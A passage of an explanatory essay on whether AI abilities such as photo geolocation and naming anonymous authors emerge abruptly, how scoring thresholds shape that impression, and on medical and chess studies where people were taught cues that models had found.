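| 0.80 | 11% | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.7 |

Judged only by their finished answers, the first two models look useless, the third poor and the fourth fairly good. But the penalty falls by 3.8, 3.0 and 2.5 bits from each model to the next, so by that measure the last improvement was the smallest.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right. In six of their tasks, they found that the penalty was falling even among small models that still scored at chance. But this didn't explain why scores jumped at the sizes they did, or show at what size the next jump would come.

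Multiple-choice questions also have a threshold, because a model scores only when it ranks the right option first. If the right option's probability rises from 15 to 30 per cent while a wrong one's falls from 40 to 35, the score stays at zero, but a small further shift brings full marks. So the score on a single question has to jump. Across thousands of varied questions, models should cross the threshold at different sizes, and the average score should rise gradually unless the questions share an obstacle that models overcome all at once. A steep rise in a broad average is therefore better evidence of a real change than a jump on one question.

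Later research has made jumps in ability easier to predict but has not explained all of them away. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments with 25 collections of training text. Scores based on probabilities made results on five standard benchmarks over 80 per cent predictable from runs using 0.01 per cent of the computing power. The paper also cites an argument that abilities follow a model's training penalty more closely than its size, and that an apparent jump often occurs when the penalty falls below some threshold. If so, a well-trained small model could gain an ability before a poorly trained large one.

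Other jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting values can score in two separate groups instead of clustering around an average. The average could rise smoothly with model size even though each model had either learned the task or not, so averaging can hide jumps, just as exact-match scoring can create them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds reorganisations in small models that don't show in the usual training loss curve but appear in other statistics, such as the vocabulary of the text the models produce.

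A test of whether geolocation ability appears abruptly as models grow would need to train models of closely spaced sizes on the same data and measure their errors in kilometres. Most published comparisons are between different companies' models, so they don't separate the effects of size from those of training.

### Geolocation from one release to the next

AI geolocation predates o3. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's older model o1 came first on the DeepGuessr benchmark, with o3 and Gemini close behind. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a related problem with Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. People who only used models large enough to have an ability would never learn that smaller ones lacked it. Most people discovered AI geolocation in a similar way, through one striking model, without having tried its predecessors.

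The apparent gap between two models depends heavily on how close a guess must be to count as a hit. Goedecke ran GPT-5.4 on the same 200 photographs as o3. o3 came within 25 km on 58 photographs, more than twice GPT-5.4's 26. Within 500 km, the figures were 176 and 148, a lead of only 19 per cent for o3.

Distance is usually the safer measure, but a median distance can jump too. In results from Mukherjee and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city in just over half of its rounds when it chose its own views of each place, so its median error was only 5 km. When it received four fixed views instead, it named the right city 39.5 per cent of the time and had a median error of 118 km. Choosing its own views cut the median error by a factor of 24 but the mean only from 1,447 to 1,099 km.

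Piper's test of whether Claude could name her as the author of her drafts has the same problem more severely, because she saw only Claude's top guess. Suppose one model gives Matthew Yglesias a probability of 30 per cent and Piper 28, and its successor gives Piper 31 and Yglesias 29. The successor seems to have gained a new ability, although it hardly differs from the older model. Recording the probabilities, or asking many times and counting the answers, would measure the change.

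Desai and colleagues did repeat their test, running Claude Fable 5.2 five times on their Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 per cent. It named the right user in all five runs for 25 per cent of the comments, in only some runs for 12 per cent, and in none for 63 per cent. So for about a third of the comments it attributed correctly at least once, a single test might have shown a failure.

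### A steady trend on a different task

The longest series of results across releases is for detecting AI authorship, not for identifying places or names. Desai and colleagues gave a sample of 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. The models had to judge separately whether the prose and the ideas came from a person or an AI. The share of documents on which both judgements were right rose from 27 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024 to 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 91 per cent for Fable 5.2.

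Requiring both judgements to be right makes the rise look steeper, as in the ten-step example.

| Model | Prose right | Ideas right | Product of the two | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 54% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 80% | 60% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94% | 97% | 91% | 91% |

The joint score more than tripled, while accuracy on each judgement rose by about 40 percentage points. Guessing would get each judgement right half the time and both right a quarter of the time, so GPT-4o was barely above chance. The improvement seems to have been fast but fairly continuous, although it might look like emergence from these three models alone. Other releases scored in between, with DeepSeek V3 at 28 per cent, DeepSeek R1 at 38, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 46 and o3 at 54.

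The joint score also correlated closely with general ability, at 0.94 across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The same may not hold for naming a person, since a model can recognise machine-written prose without knowing anything about the people who might have written a text.

Skill at distinguishing people from AI does not carry over to photographs either. Two of the newer models did better than o3 at that task but worse at geolocation.

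| Model | Both judgements right, in Desai and colleagues | Median error on Goedecke's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 83 km |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 163 km |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 157 km |

With a sample of 200 photographs, the difference between o3 and the newer models is unlikely to be due to chance. But the photographs came from only three websites, so the newer models may not be worse on photographs from other sources. GPT-5.5 was also the third-best model in the World Cup rounds, which didn't include o3. Still, a newer model that is better in general isn't necessarily better at geolocation.

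The series of models tested on naming people is too short to show the shape of a trend. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right user for 17 per cent of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released seven weeks later, did so for 31 per cent. On the anonymous conference reviews, accuracy rose only from 49 to 55 per cent. Fable 5.2 also ran at a setting that allowed more reasoning. This probably explains little of the gap, because running Opus 5.5 at the same setting on a smaller sample raised its accuracy on users it had any knowledge of by only half a percentage point, to 56 per cent. Fable 5.2 scored 70 per cent on the users it had knowledge of.

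### Whether o3 had practised

Training on the task might explain o3's skill if general ability doesn't. Wei and colleagues warn that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better data can bring it out in smaller models. In one of their examples, teaching models to follow instructions made large models better at new tasks but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. Another team soon got the same benefit in models of a different design that were smaller than those large ones.

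Daniel Kang argued in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style tasks. Specialised systems with enough data have been beating people since AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated a champion in 2016, and Stanford students had already built one, PIGEON, that beat people at GeoGuessr. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train o3 on an enormous range of tasks with answers that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the developers adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Geolocation is ideal for this because any photograph with coordinates provides a question, and a program can measure the distance between the guess and the true place. Kang's rule of thumb was that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on any task you can think of that has an easily checked answer.

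Scott Alexander thought this made sense, and that the model might have identified the beach because it had practised GeoGuessr and become very good at it, rather than because of general intelligence.

He replied that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had done almost as well on DeepGuessr as the models that reason at length. He expected that they had received less of this later training, probably too little to include GeoGuessr. He added that people who knew how OpenAI had trained o3 were also amazed, which would be odd if the company had set out to teach it the game.

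The DeepGuessr scores are good evidence that a model can do well without the kind of training that produced o3, but they don't show that o3 had no practice or gained nothing from it. Alexander was also guessing about what GPT-4o's training contained. Under Kang's argument, o3's successor should be even better at every easily checked task. The decline on Goedecke's photographs counts against this, unless OpenAI later dropped geolocation from the training, which would suggest that o3's skill had depended on practice. OpenAI has not published a list of o3's training tasks, so both explanations remain possible.

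The effect of training is clearer in a smaller model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested Geo-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for geography by reinforcement learning. Its results from four fixed views are below, alongside those of two general-purpose models.

| Model | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| Geo-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 63% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout (109 billion) | 60% | 21% |
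| Gemini 3.0 Flash (size unpublished) | 66% | 40% |

With the right training, Geo-R1 matched Llama 4 Scout, a model fifteen times its size, at naming countries. It did much worse than Gemini at naming cities, perhaps because recognising thousands of cities takes more parameters than recognising the look of a country. Its training was also narrow, and when Geo-R1 had to choose its own views, the software could not read 87 per cent of the actions it wrote.

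People also become champions through practice, so learning that o3 had practised would make its success less mysterious, but it would not show which cues o3 had learned to use.

### The long prompt and the extra steps

Users can't retrain o3, but they can try to make it work harder. Piper wrote a thousand-word prompt to do this, and many people who tried it were impressed.

Goedecke tested Piper's long prompt on 200 photographs, 12 of them taken indoors, from Wikimedia Commons, the wildlife site iNaturalist and Geograph, which collects pictures of the British and Irish landscape. With a plain prompt, o3 came within 25 km on 58 photographs and within 100 km on 109. With Piper's prompt, the figures were 59 and 99. Differences this small could be chance, so the test doesn't show that the long prompt does harm, but it makes a large benefit on ordinary photographs very unlikely. Some of these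 public pictures may have been in o3's training data, but that would have helped it with either prompt.

The long prompt also added only about a second to the average time o3 spent on a photograph, although the longest time rose from about five minutes to ten.

Goedecke has a convincing explanation for the prompt's reputation. If a model is already good at a task, it will still be good when given elaborate instructions, and people will credit the instructions. Piper built her prompt from o3's own advice, and a model will produce plausible advice whether or not it helps. Goedecke's whole test took about six hours and cost about $15.

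Extra steps did not reliably help either. Mukherjee and colleagues limited models to eight actions in their main test, but also ran three models with no limit. From the sixth action onwards, they asked these three to reconsider their exploration and guess or carry on.

| Model | Average actions, limit of eight | Average actions, no limit | Mean error, limit of eight | Mean error, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
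| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 5.4 | 1,689 km | 1,578 km |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.9 | 10.1 | 900 km | 1,218 km |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.6 | 23.0 | 1,779 km | 3,137 km |

Another table in the same paper gives slightly different errors for the runs without a limit, but the changes go in the same direction. The two models that used the extra steps did worse. The one that improved took fewer steps, so its gain probably came from the request to reconsider. Without the limit, each round cost about 30 times as much for GPT-5 Mini and about 56 times as much for Llama 4 Scout.

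The models' opening guesses mostly predicted whether they would succeed. The median error of that guess was 847 km in rounds where they eventually named the right city, compared with 2,341 km in rounds where they failed. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a model keeps interpreting new evidence as support for what it has already written. That may be right, but a place that is hard to recognise from one view is often hard to recognise from twenty, and this alone would produce much of the pattern. Inserting a wrong opening guess in a randomly chosen half of the rounds would distinguish between the two explanations.

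Exploration has some use. The five general-purpose models' mean errors were 466 to 1,079 km larger when software picked their actions at random than when they chose their own. Looking in the right direction evidently matters more than looking for longer. The strongest agents in the World Cup rounds also explored little. Mao and colleagues report that the best four averaged at most 3.1 moves per round, although three of them made eight or nine when the task was to find something out of sight.

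### What more reasoning can recover

Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model spends on intermediate text before it answers, helps more clearly when the model knows something but can't easily recall it. Desai and colleagues measured this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Each model rated its familiarity with the accounts, then tried to name the comments' authors at several levels of effort. The table gives the share each model named correctly at the lowest and highest levels tested.

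| Familiarity with the account | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% → 8% | 0% → 0.5% | 5% → 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% → 38% | 11% → 34% | 28% → 40% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% → 85% | 61% → 76% | 57% → 64% |
| Very familiar | 88% → 89% | 76% → 88% | 71% → 82% |

All three models gained most on accounts they knew a little. Fable 5.2's rise from 8 to 38 per cent is the most striking result, but it is based on only 19 accounts, and the paper's text gives the final figure as 44 per cent. More than half of the rise came between the second-highest and highest effort settings. For very familiar accounts, extra effort made almost no difference to Fable 5.2, while the other two models gained 11 or 12 percentage points.

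Fable 5.2 improved less on the accounts it already knew well. It had less room to improve on them, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because its odds of being right rose about sevenfold on the slightly familiar accounts and by less than a tenth on the very familiar ones.

Desai and colleagues compare this with factual questions, where reasoning helps more with rare facts than with common ones. This is probably because writing down several candidates lets the model compare each with the comment and find one that fits unusually well. Without that step, a name that appeared only a few times in its training data may start with a probability of 2 or 3 per cent and never be ranked first. A person trying to recall a name they know does something similar by going through the alphabet.

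The same process could help with photographs. A model that lists the countries with a certain road marking may include one it would otherwise have missed. It can also catch cues that repeat one another, or a true fact applied to the wrong period. o3 had learned that dams had changed the colour of the Mekong, and a longer check might have covered when Alexander's picture was taken.

Reasoning can't supply evidence that is in neither the picture nor the model's knowledge. In ideal observer theory, it can bring a guess closer to the best possible one but not beyond it. The results for unfamiliar accounts mostly fit this. Fable 5.2 named none of the owners at its three lower settings, and the 8 per cent it named at the highest may be people it knew faintly but had rated as unknown. A model also can't use a pole that was lost when it turned the picture into numbers, unless it zooms in on the picture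 again.

Searching the web and walking down the road differ from reasoning for longer because they add evidence that the original picture lacks. A fair test of reasoning effort would therefore keep the model's tools and views the same and change only how long it reasons.

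## Cues that human experts did not know

A model could also succeed by using a cue that no person uses. The best candidates come from medicine, where models have inferred facts about patients from pictures in which specialists saw no sign of those facts. The main results date from 2017 to 2021 and come from image classifiers trained for one task, so they are weak evidence of what today's general-purpose models can do. They are still useful because researchers later taught people some of the cues that had been unknown.

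### A patient's sex from the back of the eye

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that gives the sharpest vision). Ophthalmologists study these pictures for signs of disease, but they knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, without specifying which parts of the eye to measure. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from a British health study and 999 from an American eye-screening service. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen man's picture a higher "male" score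 than a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years in the British group, where always guessing the average age would give an error of 7.1 years. They were much worse at identifying smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

Poplin and colleagues compared their networks with chance but not with doctors. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal images, each with one male and one female retina, and asked them to pick the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The AUC is also a success rate on such pairs, so the best networks outperformed the doctors by about 45 percentage points, though on different pictures.

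Other teams have since confirmed that retinal photographs contain this information. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model with an AUC of 0.93 that clinicians built without writing code. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93 from single photographs and 0.95 from both of a patient's eyes.

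It is less clear where in the eye the information is. Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that influenced the answer, and for sex the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc. But they made the maps with smaller, weaker networks, which may not have used the same cues as the best ones. Results from the clinicians' model suggest the fovea instead. On 252 photographs from another hospital, the model was right for 85 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69 per cent of eyes with a diseased fovea. Several parts of the eye may contribute.

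Ophthalmologists had no reason to look for a patient's sex in the retina, because it is already in the patient's file. GeoGuessr champions do have a reason to look for new cues, since one good cue can win a match. A cue that champions had missed after years of searching would therefore be better evidence of a human limit than one that ophthalmologists had never looked for.

### Race from X-rays

Radiologists also knew of no reliable sign of a patient's race in an X-ray. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays. A model trained on one collection still had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.98 for Black patients in the other two, so it was not relying only on features specific to one hospital.

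The team then looked for an ordinary explanation, such as a difference between Black and white patients in build or in rates of certain diseases. If such a difference explained the result, a model given only that information should do nearly as well as one given the X-ray.

| What the model had to go on | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| The chest X-ray | 0.97 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
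| The list of diagnoses alone | 0.61 |
| X-rays of patients with no recorded finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightness of bone clipped | 0.96 |

None of these explanations comes close to accounting for the result. The information was also spread across the whole X-ray. When the researchers divided each one into nine squares and blanked out any one square, the AUC for distinguishing white patients from all others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square left, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.88. The same redundancy let a geolocation model keep answering Columbus, Ohio, after it lost its main cue.

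In the most striking test, the researchers removed the coarse structure from the X-rays and left only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, but new models trained on the filtered pictures still predicted race well. The texture is probably the best candidate for a cue that people cannot learn. The test shows that it contains information about race, but not that the ordinary models used it.

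The reverse test removed the fine texture from the pictures, and models trained on them still did well until the blurring was obvious to the eye. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than chance. A person can see 16 grey squares, so at least some of the information is visible to people.

Banerjee and colleagues write that human experts cannot guess race from medical images. That may be true of experts who have never practised, but the researchers did not test radiologists on the task or try to train them.

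Later work makes the result seem somewhat less mysterious. In 2024, William Lotter reported that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence models that predict race, partly because those settings differ between groups of patients in the original datasets. Banerjee and colleagues had considered this possibility but thought it was not enough to explain their scores, and Lotter also expected many factors to contribute. If the settings are part of the explanation, the cue resembles the blur around Google's camera car, which players learned to recognise once somebody pointed it out.

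A model that seems to have found a new cue may be detecting an ordinary one indirectly. In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained models on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and got AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. A knee X-ray presumably doesn't show what someone eats or drinks, so the models were more likely detecting things that correlate with diet, such as the patient's sex or the clinic that took the picture.

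### Patterns too faint to see

A theory from machine learning explains how a cue could be real but invisible to people. It was first proposed to explain adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes work because networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the answer well but are brittle and make no sense to people.

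Suppose a network has to choose between two answers, written as y = +1 and y = −1, and f(x) is a number that it computes from the picture x. The feature is useful if, averaged over many pictures,

E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

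A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose photographs from two places differ only in a fixed, irregular pattern across 10,000 pixels, too faint for a person to see. Each pixel is on average slightly brighter or darker in one place than in the other, by 3 per cent of its standard deviation. Someone who compared one photograph from each place using a single pixel would correctly identify which was which 50.8 per cent of the time. If the pixels vary independently, a program that adds up all 10,000 differences would be right 98 per cent of the time. But someone trying to fool the program could shift each pixel by that same 3 per cent, a change also too faint to see, and make it classify pictures of the first place as pictures of the second.

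These cues add up in the same way that forty weak cues add up to a region, but there are far more of them and each is far weaker. They are brittle in the sense that a change designed to cancel the pattern can defeat them. Random noise of the same size would hardly matter, so copying a picture by screenshot, as Scott Alexander did, wouldn't necessarily remove such a cue.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on a collection of photographs. They chose a new label for each one at random, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and altered the photograph until a network classified it that way. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. Yet a second network trained on these pictures correctly classified about 63 per cent of unaltered photographs of ten kinds of object, where guessing would get 10 per cent. It must have learned from the faint patterns, since nothing else in the pictures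 matched the labels.

Researchers have since questioned how much these patterns matter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they are of little use to networks trained in other ways, including by contrastive training, the method used to train CLIP, on which PIGEON is built. It concluded that the patterns are more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern at all and instead exploit a flaw in one network. Fooling a geolocation model with invisible changes therefore does not show that it locates ordinary photographs by invisible cues.

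The theory makes it quite plausible that some cues are ones people cannot learn, but it doesn't show that geolocation models depend on them. Ilyas and colleagues inferred from the patterns' brittleness that people cannot understand them, and did not try to teach them to anyone.

### Teaching ophthalmologists what the network found

Researchers can test whether people are able to use a cue by teaching it to them. One successful lesson is enough to show that people could use the cue and just hadn't discovered it, even if they might never have found it without a machine. A failed lesson is weaker evidence, because the teaching may have been poor or too short.

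Delavari and colleagues ran this test on retinas. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, then made images showing what influenced it, including retinas altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions had thicker, more prominent vessels and a sharper optic disc. The researchers used these images to list 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes, such as a darker ring around the disc in men.

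Next they measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine statistically significant differences. Five of the nine held up in another 400 photographs. Men had a darker ring around the optic disc, and their network of vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length. Their vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina. A difference in the size of the optic disc that had looked large in the first 100 photographs nearly vanished in the next 400.

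Finally, they taught the differences to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people who had never worked with retinal pictures. The lesson took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation, then 50 practice pairs with answers.

| | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

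Both groups went from guessing to being right about two-thirds of the time. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, before or after. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick-sexing, where finding the cue was also harder than learning to use it.

The study had no group that practised without being told about the five differences. Repeating the test is unlikely to have helped, because nobody received answers during it, but the 50 practice pairs alone could have taught people something. Either way, people learned to use information in the pictures that specialists had never used before, so the main conclusion holds.

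A score of 66 per cent is still far below 97. Part of the reason is that the researchers took the cues from a weak network. They had trained it on 3,306 images, compared with nearly 1.8 million for Poplin and colleagues, and it had an AUC of only 0.73 on the better of its two test sets. The share of the gap that teaching closed is

(score after − score before) / (model's score − score before)

For the ophthalmologists, this is 67 per cent of the gap to the network that supplied the cues and 31 per cent of the gap to the best network.

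The five differences were also small, which limited how well anyone could use them to tell men's retinas from women's. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex, and d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. Someone who is shown one retina of each sex and uses only that measurement will correctly pick which is the man's with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest difference, in the number of junctions, had a d of 0.30 in the 400 photographs, which gives a success rate of 58 per cent. If all five measurements were independent, their combined d would be the square root of the sum of the squared d values, about 0.55, which gives 65 per cent. They can't be fully independent, since vessels with more junctions also have more branches.

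So if the test pictures resembled those 400, people got about as much information from the five differences as the differences contained, or slightly more. Their score reflects how little they had been taught, so it isn't evidence that human eyes can't do better. The fovea, which the lesson left out, could contain further cues. Other cues could be unusable to people whatever they were taught, and this study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

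The study also does not establish for certain that the network used the five differences. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) credits the research with revealing how AI tells male from female retinas. The study itself is more careful and treats the images of the network's behaviour as inspiration for hypotheses about eyes. To show the link, the researchers would have had to, for instance, alter the vessels in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changed.

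### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

Chess offers a harder test, because the human pupils were among the best players in the world and the machine was better than all of them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet it learned much of what people know about the game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers.

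Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the rest, the concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the program's internal numbers at the same point in the two lines, they looked for the simplest v satisfying

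v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A v that satisfies this describes something the better line has more of. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.)

The researchers then filtered the concepts in two stages, and fewer than 2 per cent survived both. They first kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns in human games could describe them too well.

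Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to the grandmasters, partly because the researchers found them hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the opponent's king, and a few moves later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because of that weakness.

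| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

The study is small, with four players and about a hundred puzzles, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this. The researchers made that comparison only for the weaker version of AlphaZero, not for people, and found that it learned more from the concept puzzles.

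Schut and colleagues selected concepts they could teach, so their success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The candidates they discarded don't show how much people can't learn, since many may have been useless or already familiar. The study does suggest that extremely strong players can learn some of the knowledge behind superhuman play, even though people had not found it in centuries of chess.

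### The missing lesson for photographs

None of the geolocation or authorship studies described so far took a cue from a model and taught it to people. Qian and colleagues came closest, but they did the reverse, adding clues from human experts to the questions they asked models. Without a teaching study, nobody can say whether o3 or its successors use a cue that people couldn't learn.

The medical results apply only partly to photographs of places. They show that an image can contain a great deal of information that the people who regularly read such images have never noticed, and this is very likely true of photographs of places too. But the retinal result was so impressive because the networks were nearly perfect while ophthalmologists were guessing. The scored GeoGuessr matches show no such gap. The best players remain about level with the models or ahead of them, so there is much less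 unexplained success that hidden cues could account for.

AI models may still use some cues that human experts don't know. The models in GeoRC missed distant poles and signs that experts used, but the best of them named the correct country almost as often as the experts did. The models probably made up for what they missed with wider knowledge of ordinary cues, but possibly with cues unknown to the experts.

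Researchers could find out by adapting the retinal experiment. They would choose two regions that a model can tell apart in new, private photographs but champions cannot, and show both the model and the champions pairs of pictures, one from each region. They would then edit the pictures until they found a change that reversed the model's answers, and describe that change as simply as they could. One group of players would learn the cue from this description and practise with answers given, while another group would get the same practice without the description.

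The main result would be the share of the gap that each group closed. If the players who had the description nearly caught up with the model, the cue would be one more that people can learn from flashcards, like bollards and blurred number plates. If they were still guessing after months of practice, while the model kept getting nine pairs out of ten right, that would be evidence for the difference view of a kind that is currently missing. The same design would work for two writers whose prose a model can tell apart but an experienced editor cannot.
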